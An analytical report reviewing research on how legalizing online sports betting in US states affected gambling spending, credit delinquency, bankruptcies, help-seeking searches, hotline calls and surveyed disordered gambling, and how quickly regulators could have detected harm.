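A deposit that one household can easily afford may ruin another, so *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, 2024) measures gambling relative to income. Its "rate of irresponsible gambling" is the share of people whose net spending (deposits minus withdrawals) exceeds a given percentage of their monthly income. The paper calculates this rate at thresholds of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%.

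*Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk* (McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur, 2024), last revised in April 2026, uses a sample of 1.2 million people in 11 legalizing states and 12 control states. Its first draft followed 717,724 people who had used an online gambling company between January 2019 and September 2023, and compared 14 states that launched betting apps with 18 that had no relevant policy change.

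Their method, generalized synthetic control, builds a separate prediction for each state of what would have happened without legalization. It works in three steps:

1. Use the control states to find patterns over time that many states share, such as a rise in gambling during football season.
2. Use the months before launch to estimate how strongly each legalizing state follows those patterns.
3. Project the patterns past the launch date, and count the gap between the projection and the actual outcome as the effect.

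Suppose that before Ohio's launch, football season added $3 per person to gambling there and $2 in the control states. Ohio then gets a weight of 1.5 on the football pattern. If the season later adds $4 in the control states, the method predicts $6 for Ohio without legalization and attributes anything above $6 to the launch. Difference-in-differences would have predicted $4 and so overstated the effect by $2. The method needs enough months before launch to estimate the weights, which is why Taylor and colleagues left out states that launched in early 2019. Two newer difference-in-differences estimators gave similar results on most of their measures.

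In the 2024 draft, launches raised the share of people spending more than 1% of their income on gambling by 2.9 percentage points, and the share spending more than 10% by 0.5 points. The increase at the 10% threshold was around five times as large in the bottom third of incomes as in the top third. Taylor and colleagues had income data for only about a third of the panel, though that group's spending looked similar to the rest of the panel's.

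The later versions report smaller effects, most likely because they use a broader panel with fewer regular gamblers, which again dilutes the measured effect. The February 2025 version of *The Effects of Sports Betting Legalization on Irresponsible Gambling* found that the share gambling more than 1% of their income rose from 0.2% to 1.0%. The April 2026 revision puts the increase at 0.78 percentage points.

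In the 2025 version, spending and the share of people spending more than 1% of their income both rose sharply in the first month and then held steady. But McCarthy and colleagues found that new users' contributions faded within months, while spending by returning users persisted and grew. About 42% of the effect on the 1% measure came from people who crossed the threshold in consecutive three-month periods, and this part kept growing. A regulator who watched only the total would have missed this growth and might have concluded that the novelty had worn off.

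The three teams' estimates of the increase in spending differ by a factor of four:

| Study | Increase per quarter | Unit | Path after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goss and Mangrum | $46 | household | still rising after three years |
| Baker and colleagues (2024 draft) | $25 | household | rose, then leveled off near $60 after three years |
| McCarthy and colleagues | $11 | individual | roughly stable |

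Some of the difference between the estimates comes from definitions, because a household can contain several bettors. The periods also differ, since Goss and Mangrum's data run two years longer and exclude launches before 2020. All three datasets show an immediate jump in spending, but whether the average person's spending keeps growing is unresolved.

### Whether deposits are losses

Walker and Evans argue in *How Bad Sports Betting Research Can Lead to Bad Sports Betting Regulations* that three working papers from 2024 have serious methodological problems, and that journalists and policymakers treated them as authoritative anyway. Dan Savickas of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, gives their objections in more detail in a Blaze Media opinion piece, *The myth of the online gambling ‘epidemic’* (2025). According to Savickas, the paper on savings counted unresolved bets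 as losses, mixed sports betting with online casino games and ignored daily fantasy sports.

Deposits overstate losses. In Taylor and colleagues' panel, the average gambler deposited $1,375 over nearly five years and withdrew $742, more than half of that amount. But a small group made most of the withdrawals. At least three-quarters of gamblers never withdrew anything, and fewer than 5% withdrew more than they deposited. A typical bettor's deposits are therefore nearly always either lost or still in the app.

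Bank records from the first months can overstate customers' losses because they count deposits that are still in the app. If a new customer deposits $200 in September and has $120 left at the end of the month, the records show $200 of spending, although the customer has lost only $80. Part of any first-month surge in spending is therefore money that customers still have. Free bets can make the records understate betting, since customers can use them without depositing.

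Over longer periods, researchers can check net deposits against the revenue sportsbooks report. Taylor and colleagues estimate that legalization brought operators about $3 to $4 in taxable revenue, which is what customers lost, per resident per month in states without online casinos. The panel estimate in the April 2026 version is $3.64 per person per month. The match is partly luck, because residents include children and the panel covers only adults, but it would be unlikely if net deposits were badly wrong. Baker and colleagues also got similar results for betting when they subtracted withdrawals.

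Some of the measured increase may come from casino games, because a payment to DraftKings can fund blackjack as easily as a football bet. But only seven states allowed online casinos, and Taylor and colleagues report the other states separately. In those states, the share of people spending over 1% of income also rose by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Fantasy sports are less of a concern, because payments to DraftKings and FanDuel for fantasy contests were already in the data before sports betting launched. A customer who switched from fantasy to betting therefore adds nothing to the estimated increase.

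Savickas also argues that legalization brought an existing black market into the open. Bank records can't show how much betting moved from offshore sites, because the researchers counted only payments to known legal brands. Someone who moved $100 a month from an offshore site to FanDuel would look like a new bettor. But that person would have no reason to invest less, so the fall in investment is evidence that much of the betting was new.

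### Whether spending is harm

Tenfold growth in deposits does not necessarily mean tenfold growth in harm. Savickas notes that the median bettor wagered only $750 in a year, which would mean a loss of $75 if sportsbooks kept 10%. But the median is a poor guide to harm, because the highest-spending 3% of gamblers in Taylor and colleagues' panel produced about half of operators' net revenue.

The 1% threshold is meant to mark the point where gambling spending becomes dangerous. It comes from the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction, which pooled 11 long-running surveys and found that harms rose more steeply once people spent more than 1% of their monthly income on gambling. Taylor and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study that compared the monopoly operator's spending records with gamblers' answers to a problem-gambling questionnaire. It found that risk was fairly flat below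 about 1% of income and climbed rapidly above it.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. People who are depressed or impulsive may both gamble more and get into more trouble. A loss of 1% of income can also be harmless, since someone earning $10,000 a month can lose $100 without noticing. A rise in the share of people losing more than 1% of their income is therefore best treated as a sign of where regulators should look for harm. The 10% threshold is more convincing evidence of harm, because few people can lose a tenth of their income month after month without giving up something important.

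Reduced saving is a stronger sign of harm, but a person may reasonably prefer betting to a larger pension, though only if they understand what they are likely to lose. Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* reports that a sizable share of bettors see betting as an investment strategy, and nearly all of them lose money on it. Overdrafts and growing card debt are clearer signs of harm. Delinquencies and bankruptcies are clearer still, but they take longer to appear.

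### What sportsbooks can see

A sportsbook's own records would fill most of the gaps in the bank data. Besides deposits and bets, they show details that banks cannot see: the betting account's balance, the product the customer used, and how the customer behaves after a loss. Operators already act on individual accounts to protect their revenue; Taylor and colleagues note that most limit or ban customers who win too much.

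Even complete betting records would not identify every customer in trouble. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2014 study that applied machine learning to gamblers' records to predict why they had closed their accounts. The size, frequency, variability and trend of their bets were not enough to identify probable problem gamblers with reasonable accuracy. A sportsbook doesn't know whether a customer who loses $500 is rich or has just missed his rent. Bank records can show this, so the two sources are most useful together.

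Sportsbooks report their total wagers and revenue to state regulators, many of which publish the figures. These totals show a boom in betting within weeks, but not who is losing. States can require sportsbooks to share anonymized account records as a condition of their licenses. Without such records, independent researchers have had to rely on commercial data. Two of the three teams got theirs from unnamed companies, which makes it hard for a regulator or a critic to rerun the analysis.

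### The four lags in transaction data

| Outcome | Onset lag | Recording lag | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| More deposits | under a month | days | over 3 years |
| More people spending above 1% of income | about a month | weeks | over 3 years |
| Less investment | 2 to 3 years | days | about 18 months |

The publication lags depend on when the data could first have shown an effect. Online betting launched in Illinois and Colorado in June 2020. One or two launches were enough to reveal the jump in deposits, so card data could have shown it by the end of that year. Taylor and colleagues posted their paper in June 2024, about three and a half years later. Detecting the fall in investment required more time and more states. By the end of 2022, 11 states had had betting apps for at least two years, and Baker and colleagues released their first draft in July 2024, about a year and a half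 later.

Waiting for peer review would have added about two more years. It would also have changed the numbers a regulator relied on, because the first draft's figure of $2 per dollar bet lasted only four months.

The response lag began in the summer of 2024. In January 2025, Baker presented the results to Minnesota legislators, with slides that gave the newer estimate of about $1 (Baker and colleagues, 2025). Minnesota had not legalized sports betting, so its legislators could use the findings to decide whether to allow the apps, but not to correct existing rules.

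## Credit records: debts that surfaced after one to four years

Financial trouble from betting shows up later in credit files than in bank accounts. Two research teams that studied credit files found more overdue debt after betting apps launched. They disagree about whether bankruptcies rose and how far credit scores fell, and one team reversed an important finding between its draft and the journal version.

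### Bankruptcies after two years

Hollenbeck and colleagues used the University of California Consumer Credit Panel, a 2% sample of American adults with a credit report. They kept people with at least one active account and dropped anyone who moved between states. That left 4.4 million people, whose files they followed every quarter from March 2016 to June 2023.

They ran each comparison twice. One version started the clock at a state's first legal sports bet of any kind. The other started it when betting apps launched, covered 23 states and the District of Columbia, and left out states with only retail betting. The October 2024 draft gives these results:

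| Measure | Any legal betting | Online access |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit score after four years | down 0.3% | down about 1% |
| Bankruptcy filings | no clear change | up 25–30% by years three to four |
| Debt in collections | no clear change | up about 8% |
| Auto loan delinquency | up 9% | up 5% |
| Credit card delinquency | no clear change | down about 3% |
| Total credit card limits | down 1.6% | down 2.7% |

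Credit card limits began to fall right after launch. Bankruptcy filings did not rise for about two years, which makes sense because people usually file only after they have run out of other options. Debt consolidation loans, which replace several debts with one, also became more common after about two years, but that increase could be due to chance.

The increase in bankruptcies peaked late, at 25–30%. Before legalization, 0.072% of people filed for bankruptcy in a typical quarter. Across all the quarters after launch, online access raised that rate by an average of about 0.01 percentage points, or around 14%.

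Hollenbeck and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 30,000 extra bankruptcies a year and $8 billion of extra debt in collections. The $8 billion looks too high. An 8% increase is about $30 per person, and only about 120 million adults lived in places with betting apps, so the total should be under $4 billion.

Auto loan delinquency rose more under legal betting of any kind than under online access, which also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that online access drives most of the harm. Young men in low-income counties seemed to fare worst, but few of the differences between groups were statistically significant.

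### Missed payments after one year

Goss and Mangrum used a larger sample, the New York Fed's 5% panel of Equifax credit reports, and followed it into 2025. Delinquency began to rise about a year after launch. By the end of the third year it was up by half a percentage point, with no sign of leveling off. Their main estimate of 0.31 points is lower because it averages the effect across all quarters after the first year.

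The share could have risen every quarter even if the number of new defaults stayed constant, because a borrower who stops paying can remain more than 90 days overdue for a long time.

Median credit scores stayed flat for two years and then fell. By year three they were down about one point, a decline that is hard to distinguish from chance. Goss and Mangrum estimate an average fall of 0.90 points (standard error 0.76) when they compare counties, and 1.07 points (standard error 0.54) when they compare ZIP codes, which gives them many more observations.

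Delinquency rose most among borrowers under 40. The table shows the change in percentage points, with the rate before legalization in brackets.

| Age | Auto loans | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | +0.55 (9.80%) | +1.02 (12.85%) |
| 40 to 64 | +0.51 (7.00%) | +0.09 (9.96%) |
| Over 65 | +0.06 (4.87%) | −0.21 (4.76%) |

The increase in card delinquency among people under 40 is the most reliable of these, at 3.6 times its standard error. Each of the two auto loan increases is a little under twice its standard error. Mortgage delinquency did not change in any age group. Student loan delinquency seemed to rise, but the pandemic pause on repayments makes that result hard to interpret.

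Credit scores, by contrast, fell most among people aged 40 to 64, by 1.65 points, and the change among people under 40 was unclear. Goss and Mangrum suggest that a missed payment takes more points off a high score, which older borrowers tend to have.

Delinquency on any kind of debt rose by 0.81 percentage points among people under 40 and by 0.23 points among those aged 40 to 64. Dividing 0.81 by the 3.1% take-up rate implies a 26-point increase among new bettors under 40. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because more than 3.1% of young people took up betting.

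### Where the results conflict

*Management Science* has since accepted Hollenbeck's paper, and its results changed considerably from the draft. In the journal version, Hollenbeck and colleagues report that adding online betting lowered average credit scores by about 12 points and raised credit card delinquency, which they had reported as falling in the draft.

*Residents Of Sports Betting States Have Worse Finances*, an article on the advocacy site GamblingHarm.org, quotes revised text that puts the increases in delinquency at roughly 25% for credit cards and 27% for auto loans. Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests* reverses the two percentages. UCLA Anderson Review's *As States Permitted Online Sports Gambling, Citizens' Personal Financial Health Suffered* seems to describe an intermediate version, in which credit scores fell about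 2% and both kinds of delinquency rose about 8%.

| Measure | Hollenbeck and colleagues, October 2024 | Hollenbeck and colleagues, revised | Goss and Mangrum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | average down about 7 points after four years | average down about 12 points | median down about 1 point after three years |
| Bankruptcy | filings up 25–30% by years three to four | filings up about 25% | no rise |
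| Card delinquency | down about 3% | up 25% or 27% | up 8% under age 40, unclear overall |
| Auto loan delinquency | up 5% | up 25% or 27% | up 6% |
| Debt in collections | up 8% | up 9% | not studied |

According to Daily Citizen, the revised study still covers the period to June 2023. The changes therefore came from the analysis, not from newer data.

Goss and Mangrum left out states that launched sports betting before 2020, but this does not explain why their estimates conflict with the revised Hollenbeck results, since including those states widens the gap slightly.

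### New filings and old flags

The two bankruptcy results may not conflict. Hollenbeck and colleagues measured new filings, while Goss and Mangrum counted everyone with a bankruptcy flag on their credit report. A flag typically stays there for seven to ten years, and many of the flags they counted therefore came from bankruptcies unrelated to betting apps.

A 25% rise in bankruptcy filings would add about 0.018 percentage points to the share of people who file each quarter, or 0.07 points over a full year. Goss and Mangrum's estimate has a standard error of 0.18 points, too large to detect that increase. Their event study also stops three years after launch, before most of the increase that Hollenbeck and colleagues found.

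The estimate is a fall of 0.25 points, and the fall is statistically significant among people under 40. Betting is unlikely to prevent bankruptcies, though. The share of people with a bankruptcy flag dropped from about 4% in early 2018 to under 2% in early 2025, in states with and without betting apps, and small differences in the pace of that drop could easily hide any effect of betting.

### The 12-point fall in credit scores

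The draft's 7-point fall in credit scores and the New York Fed's 1-point fall differ partly because one team used averages and the other used medians. Suppose 5% of people in a state each lose 100 points, and all of them already had below-median scores. The average falls by 5 points, but the median doesn't move. This may be close to what happened, since Daily Citizen reports that the revised study found the largest effects among people with scores below 600. Both figures could therefore be right.

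The 12-point estimate is harder to believe. It comes from a new comparison in the journal version, which estimates the effect of adding apps in states that already had retail betting. In the draft, Hollenbeck and colleagues compared states that had betting apps with states where betting was illegal or had not yet launched. *Sports Gambling research overview* (Hollenbeck, 2025), slides filed with a Minnesota Senate committee in January, still defined online access that way.

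The natural controls for that comparison are states with retail betting but no apps. By June 2023 there were only about nine, including Mississippi, Montana and the Dakotas. If credit scores in those states rose faster than elsewhere for an unrelated reason, the apps would appear to cause harm that they did not cause.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the other main result in the same abstract, that legal betting of any kind, including in states with apps, lowered scores by only 0.7 points. Daily Citizen reports that 19 of the 33 states in the study added online betting. If scores in those 19 fell by 12 points and scores in the rest did not change, the average drop would be about 7 points. The average would be smaller if the apps came late in the study period, but most states added them within a year or so of retail betting.

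A 12-point fall in the average credit score also implies a very large fall among the people who bet. If it all came from the 3.1% who took up betting, their scores would have fallen by about 390 points on average, on a scale from 300 to 850. If it came from the 19% of Americans who had betting apps in the survey, the average fall would be about 63 points, even though that group includes people who bet a few dollars a month. Lenders cutting credit to people who don't bet could have caused some of the fall, but that effect would also have to be large.

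### Whether lenders cut credit first

Milton (2024) reports in *States that legalized online sports betting saw bankruptcies and debt collections jump* that the fall in card delinquency found in the draft surprised Hollenbeck. Hollenbeck attributed the fall to card companies, which knew about the betting and had lowered limits to restrain it. Card companies can see payments to sportsbooks, so they could have reacted within weeks.

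But the cut looks too large to have fallen only on bettors. People in the sample had an average of about $13,800 in total card limits, so a 2.7% reduction is roughly $370 per person, averaged over bettors and non-bettors. If lenders had cut limits only for the 3.1% who took up betting, the average cut for that group would have been about $12,000, or nearly the whole of an average person's limits. Either lenders also cut limits for many people who never bet, as Hollenbeck and colleagues suspect, or something unrelated to betting lowered limits in those states.

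Baker and colleagues found in their 2024 draft that available credit also fell among financially constrained households. This only weakly supports the lender explanation, because available credit falls when a customer's balance rises, even if the limit stays the same.

The lender explanation matters less now that the revised paper reports rising card delinquency. Goss and Mangrum also found signs of a much smaller rise, at least among people under 40. A regulator who relied on the 2024 draft would have concluded that card companies had protected themselves and might have looked only at other kinds of debt.

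### The pandemic objection

Mandel (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, argues that the pandemic's effect on household finances may explain the apparent harm. Mandel is chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank. He points out that Hollenbeck's data cover perhaps the most volatile period for household finances in history. The savings rate rose to almost 25% when people could not go out and fell to 2.5% when the economy reopened. In between, the government put $1.8 trillion into household budgets.

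Mandel names no funder in the report, and Edelstein (2025) mentions none in an interview with him, *New Study Challenges Common Negative Sports Betting Narrative*. InfluenceWatch puts the institute's total contributions in 2018 at $3.1 million, but that doesn't show who paid for a report in 2025, so gambling industry funding is neither established nor ruled out. Most of Mandel's figures come from court statistics and published credit scores, so critics can check them regardless of who funded the report.

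The pandemic could explain the bankruptcy result if it hurt the legalizing states more than the others. Hollenbeck and colleagues checked 13 state policies and found little sign of this, but their estimates for years three to four depend on states that launched betting between August 2018 and June 2020. For those states, years three to four fell between August 2021 and June 2023, when pandemic aid was running out and prices were rising fast. If people in those states suffered more from the loss of aid, the effect would look the same as delayed harm from betting.

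The flat trends before launch don't rule this out either. In these early states, almost all the pre-launch quarters came before the pandemic, so they can't show how the states would have responded to it.

The pandemic is much less likely to explain Goss and Mangrum's results. Their main estimates give no weight to states that launched betting before 2020. The remaining states reached their second year of betting at different times, from 2021 to 2025, and delinquency still rose with time since launch. The pandemic could explain this pattern only if its aftereffects arrived later in states that launched later and spared borrowers over 65, who showed no increase in delinquency. Mandel published five months before these results came out.

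### Mandel's own comparison

Mandel also found that consumer bankruptcies fell by 34% nationally between 2019 and 2024, and by 40% in the 15 states and the District of Columbia that had launched betting apps by 2021. They fell by 49% in New Jersey and by only 28% in Alabama, which has no legal apps. From 2023 to 2024, bankruptcies rose by almost the same percentage in states with apps (13.6%) and without them (13.9%).

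Mandel's comparison is a weak test of whether betting causes bankruptcies. Seven of the 16 early adopters had launched betting by the end of 2019, so his starting year includes some betting. He compares these states with a national average that includes them. He also doesn't check whether their bankruptcies were already following a different trend before legalization.

Even so, his numbers are hard to reconcile with the estimates by Hollenbeck and colleagues. Bankruptcies in the early states fell by 40%. If betting had raised them by 25%, they would have fallen by about 52% without it, because 0.60 ÷ 1.25 = 0.48. With the draft's average increase of 14%, the fall would still have been about 47%. Bankruptcies would therefore have to have been falling much faster in the first states to legalize than in the rest of the country, for reasons other than betting. That is possible, but it makes the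 largest bankruptcy estimates less likely.

Credit scores provide clearer evidence. Average FICO scores rose by 12.5 points in the early states between 2019 and 2024, compared with 12.4 points nationally. A one-point drop caused by betting could easily go unnoticed in those figures. If betting had caused a 12-point drop, scores in the early states would otherwise have risen by about 24 points, twice the national increase. This comparison, together with the small effect of legal betting overall, is a good reason not to use the 12-point estimate.

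Mandel told Edelstein that the harm may be there, "but it's not big enough to see." He is right about state totals, but they include too many people who don't bet to show that betting is safe for bettors.

Mandel also argues that gambling's share of consumer spending has not grown, since it was 1.07% in 2017 and 1.04% in 2024. Americans spent $207 billion on gambling in 2024, including $13.7 billion on sports betting, which was about 0.07% of consumer spending. Ordinary changes in casino and lottery spending could hide an increase that small, so we can't tell from the total how much of the sports betting was new spending.

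### The earliest date the data could have shown harm

A regulator with the New York Fed's credit panel, rerunning the comparison every quarter, could probably have detected the rise in delinquency by late 2022. This estimate comes from a rough calculation in three steps:

1. Assume that the effect is zero in the first year after launch, then rises steadily to 0.25 percentage points after two years and 0.5 after three. To be cautious, hold it at 0.5 after that.
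2. Take the standard error for one state as 0.5 points, the rough figure implied by Goss and Mangrum's national estimate. For *n* states, it is 0.5 ÷ √*n*.
3. At each date, average the expected effect over the states with at least two years of betting apps, and compare it with the standard error.

| Data up to | States with two years of apps | Expected effect | Standard error | Chance of a significant result |
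|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 54% |
| June 2022 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 75% |
| December 2022 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 87% |

The chance of detection passes 80% in the second half of 2022. That timing already includes the 90 days it takes for a debt to count as delinquent, because the assumed effect comes from recorded delinquencies. With a few months to receive and analyze the data, the regulator could have had a result in early 2023. The first draft of Hollenbeck's paper came out about a year and a half later, in July 2024.

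The answer depends heavily on whether the states that launched before 2020 are included. Without them, as in Goss and Mangrum's main estimates, the chance of detection is about 24% at the end of 2022 and 68% at the end of 2023, and it passes 80% in the first half of 2024. In that case, the first draft came out almost as soon as the data could reliably show the harm.

The true date is probably closer to late 2022, because adding the early states back changes Goss and Mangrum's estimates only slightly. Hollenbeck and colleagues also found higher delinquency on auto loans in data through June 2023, although they probably overstated the precision of their estimates by treating counties as independent.

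A regulator who had watched card debt among people under 40 might have seen the harm even sooner. The effect on this group is 3.6 times its standard error, compared with 2.8 times for everyone. If it grew at the same pace as the effect on everyone, the chance of detection would have reached 80% in early 2022. Young people were already known to bet more, so a regulator could reasonably have chosen this group in advance.

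All of these dates are somewhat optimistic because they are calculated from an effect size that nobody knew at the time. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A regulator who tested eight measures every quarter for four years would run 128 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about six would look significant even if betting did no harm. Requiring stronger evidence would prevent most of these false alarms but delay the detection of real harm.

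### The four lags in credit data

| Outcome | Onset lag | Recording lag | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| More missed payments | about 9 months | 3 to 6 months | about 18 months, or almost none without the early states |
| More bankruptcies | about 2 years | up to 3 months | at least a year |
| Lower median credit score | over 2 years | up to 3 months | probably under a year |

Delinquency starts to climb a year after legalization, but a debt counts as delinquent only when it is 90 days late, so the onset lag for missed payments is about nine months. The publication lag for bankruptcies runs from the end of Hollenbeck's data in June 2023 to the first draft in July 2024. The publication lag for median credit scores is short because their fall is barely detectable even with data into 2025.

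The response lag also began in July 2024. A regulator who wanted a second team to confirm the harm before acting would have waited another 19 months, until Goss and Mangrum published in February 2026. The two teams agreed most clearly on auto loans, where the estimated rise in delinquency was 5% in the 2024 draft and 6% in Goss and Mangrum's paper.

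## Searches, hotline calls and surveys

People who lose control of their gambling sometimes search the web for help, call a hotline or admit the problem to an interviewer. These searches, calls and survey answers are more direct evidence of addiction than bank statements or credit files, and some of them are available within days. But they depend on people recognizing a problem and deciding to mention it, and betting advertisements can change how many people do so.

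### Searches for help with gambling addiction

In February 2025, Atharva Yeola and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* covering web searches about gambling addiction, such as "gambling addiction hotline", from January 2016 to June 2024. According to Public Health Post's *Sportsbooks*, they extended the search trend from before sportsbooks opened and attributed any searches above it to legalization.

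Nationwide, searches after *Murphy* ran 23% above the projection, CBS News reports. They totaled about 6.5 to 7.3 million, which puts the excess at roughly 1.3 million. The rise began in May 2018, dipped during the pandemic and sped up after 2021. Yeola and colleagues also estimated the increase in eight states after sportsbooks opened there:

| State | Online betting launched | Searches above projection |
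|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | August 2018 | 34% |
| Pennsylvania | May 2019 | 50% |
| Illinois | June 2020 | 35% |
| Michigan | January 2021 | 37% |
| Virginia | January 2021 | 30% |
| New York | January 2022 | 37% |
| Ohio | January 2023 | 67% |
| Massachusetts | March 2023 | 47% |

Ohio and Massachusetts, the last two states to launch, had two of the three largest increases. Their figures cover only about a year and a half, when advertising was probably at its heaviest, while New Jersey's figure is an average over almost six years.

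The main concern is that the projection uses no control states, so anything else that raised searches counts as an effect of betting. Yeola wrote that the results from all eight states "make it virtually impossible that our findings occurred by chance", but this doesn't rule out other causes. The national estimate also uses only 28 months of data to project the next six years. All eight states had larger increases than the country as a whole, which is some evidence that legalization mattered, but the periods differ too much for a clean comparison.

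Pennsylvania provides a better test because its casinos took sports bets for several months before the apps arrived. Searches were 33% above the projection during five months of retail betting, and 61% above it once people could bet online. A slow upward drift in searches is unlikely to explain a jump at that moment. But retail betting was new and may have been growing anyway, and the apps brought more advertising, so easier access may not explain the whole jump. The 61% increase also seems not to have lasted, since Pennsylvania's average through June 2024 was 50% and would have been close to 60% if it had.

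Google publishes search trends free within days, so a regulator could have seen Pennsylvania's first increase by the spring of 2019. The study came out almost six years later, almost seven years after *Murphy*, and its lead author was a student researcher. The likelier reason for the delay is that no agency had the job of checking, not a lack of money or access to data.

Earlier research had suggested that such monitoring could work. *Tracking online searches for gambling activities and operators in the United Kingdom* compared searches during the pandemic with commercial data on gambling. The two moved together very closely for sports betting and poker, but not for slots. This supports using searches to track how much people bet, but it doesn't show whether searches for help track addiction.

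Skeptics think searches and hotline calls mostly track advertising. *Gambling Addiction Isn't Surging*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that ads for addiction services increase along with ads for betting, so people who already had a problem learn where to get help. It cites New Jersey, where searches rose by 34% but the share of adults with a gambling problem fell from 6.3% in 2017 to 5.6% in 2021.

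### Estimates from hotline calls

In *Let it Ride!*, Gorkem Turgut Ozer, Brad Greenwood and Anand Gopal used difference-in-differences to study suicides and calls to the national problem gambling hotline. They estimate that online betting raised calls by 22.8%, and they found no significant change when retail sportsbooks opened, according to the Costello College of Business' *Is legalized sports betting a safe bet?*. Greenwood warns there that a null result is hard to interpret. The retail finding is also hard to reconcile with Pennsylvania, where searches for help rose by a third when only retail betting was available.

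Taylor and colleagues also found an increase in hotline calls in their June 2024 draft, especially in states that legalized online casinos together with betting. The team later put the increase at 75%, according to Sports Law Expert's *Sports Betting Boom* (2025). That is more than three times Ozer's estimate, and online casinos may explain part of the difference.

Global News reports that young men's contacts with Ontario's mental health and addictions helpline about gambling rose by more than 300% after the Canadian province allowed private online gambling. The data run from 2012 to September 2025, which gives a long baseline, but the figure covers only young men, the group most likely to bet.

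### Why calls overstate the need for help

Massachusetts requires betting ads to display its hotline number, and many people call it about something other than a gambling problem. The hotline received 126 calls in January 2023. Casinos began taking sports bets on January 31, and the betting apps launched on March 10. Calls reached 656 in March, then fell every month to 266 in June.

NBC Boston reports that 1,043 of the 2,069 calls from February to June were "non-helpline" calls. Such calls continued the next year. In the 12 months to June 2024, the state counted 3,280 calls about gambling, 881 of them from people having technical trouble with a betting app, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *FY24 Problem Gambling Helpline Report* (2026). Only 578 calls led to a referral for treatment or other services.

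Three states publish enough detail about helpline calls to separate people asking for help from other callers. The figures come from the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *DPH report shows uptick in calls to state's problem gambling helpline* (2024), Carolina Journal's *Calls to NC gambling helpline up 79% since sports betting went online* and the Florida Council on Compulsive Gambling's *Florida's 888-ADMIT-IT Problem Gambling HelpLine Report* (2026).

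| State | Period | All calls or contacts | Calls or contacts for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | year to June 2022 to year to June 2023 | +121% | +41% |
| North Carolina | after the March 2024 launch | +79% | +34% |
| Florida | 2017 to 2025 | +339% | +79% |

In each state, requests for help rose less than half as fast as the total. If the same is true nationally, Ozer's 22.8% increase means the number of people asking for help rose by about 10% or less.

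Even counts of requests for help can mislead. Massachusetts made six referrals for sports betting in the year before legal betting launched, 73 in the year that included the launch and 81 in the year after. The health department calls the last change an 11% increase, but sports betting was legal for only five months of the year with 73 referrals. If nearly all of those referrals came after the launch, the monthly rate fell by about half, from roughly 15 to 7.

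In Florida, contacts for help with online sports betting rose from 242 in 2023 to 844 in 2025, after the state's only legal app returned at the end of 2023. Over the same period, contacts for help with any kind of gambling fell from 2,583 to 2,452. That total had risen by 45% in 2023, mostly before the app returned. The app probably changed what people called about, but it is less clear that it increased the number of people who needed help.

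Florida also shows that the earliest figures can be misleading. By the end of February 2024, Axios' *Calls to gambling helpline spike amid legal sports betting* had reported that calls more than doubled between December and January, while contacts for help with online gambling rose from 93 to 110 over the same period. Reason Foundation's *Florida's surge in gambling helpline calls isn't what it seems* argues that a sharp rise in calls was almost inevitable because the app's ads prominently display the helpline number.

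### When the hotline number changes

Another problem with national call data is that the hotline's phone number has changed. The National Council on Problem Gambling added 1-800-GAMBLER to its older hotline in mid-2022. It lost that number in the fall of 2025, when a court ruled against it in a dispute with a partner organization.

Omni Institute's *National Problem Gambling Helpline* (2026), an annual report prepared for the National Council on Problem Gambling, counts 377,410 contacts in 2025. Contacts averaged 36,723 a month through September, which leaves about 15,600 a month for the rest of the year, a 57% fall caused by a lawsuit. The council warns on its data dashboard, also titled *National Problem Gambling Helpline*, that readers should not treat this as a drop in people seeking help.

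The 2022 change matters more for research because it may not have affected every state equally. If betting ads were already showing 1-800-GAMBLER, adding calls to that number to the national count would have raised recorded calls mainly in states with legal betting, and researchers could have mistaken the increase for an effect of the apps.

Omni Institute tells readers not to use contact volume as a direct measure of harm or draw conclusions about legalization from it. By the same reasoning, steady call volume would not show that betting was safe.

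### Maryland's survey before and after launch

A survey avoids these problems by asking a sample of the whole population the same questions, whether or not they have seen an ad. To show change, though, someone has to have asked the questions before the launch. Maryland had. Its Center of Excellence on Problem Gambling had surveyed residents for years, and it repeated the survey from May to July 2024, about a year and a half after betting apps arrived. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Disordering Gambling Rises in Maryland After Mobile Sports Betting Legalization* gives the results:

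| Share of adults | Before the apps | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on sports online in the past year | 3% | 12% |
| Meet the criteria for disordered gambling | 4% | 5.7% |

Disordered gambling here means a pattern of symptoms reported in the survey, such as chasing losses or lying about bets, not a doctor's diagnosis. The 2024 survey reached more than 3,600 people, of whom 207 met the criteria. If the earlier survey was about as large, the increase of 1.7 percentage points is 3.4 times its standard error. Surveys usually weight some answers more to match the population, which adds error, but the increase would probably still be statistically significant. The same increase would not have been significant if each survey had reached only 1,000 people.

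New bettors could account for most of the 1.7-point increase. The share of adults betting online rose by 9 points, and 15% of Maryland's sports bettors met the criteria for disordered gambling. At that rate, the new bettors would account for 1.35 points, assuming none of them would have had a problem otherwise. The remaining 0.35 points could be due to chance, a higher rate of problems among online bettors, or something unrelated to sports betting.

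Maryland's survey had no comparison state, but national trends give a rough idea of what would have happened without the apps. Rosenthal (2026) cites surveys by the National Council on Problem Gambling in which 15% of adults gambled online in 2018, 25% in 2021 and 22% in 2024. Risky gambling behavior fell by 27% after its 2021 peak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Problem gambling*. If problems were easing elsewhere while Maryland's grew, the apps are a more plausible cause of Maryland's increase. But the national decline is measured from an unusual pandemic year, and many other states had betting apps too.

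The Maryland survey also helps explain the hotline data. Among residents with a history of disordered gambling, 13% had ever sought help, up 73% from 2022. Calls could therefore have risen steeply even if no more people had developed a problem. A regulator who counts only people seeking help would also miss about seven out of eight people who have had a gambling problem.

### Surveys that found no increase

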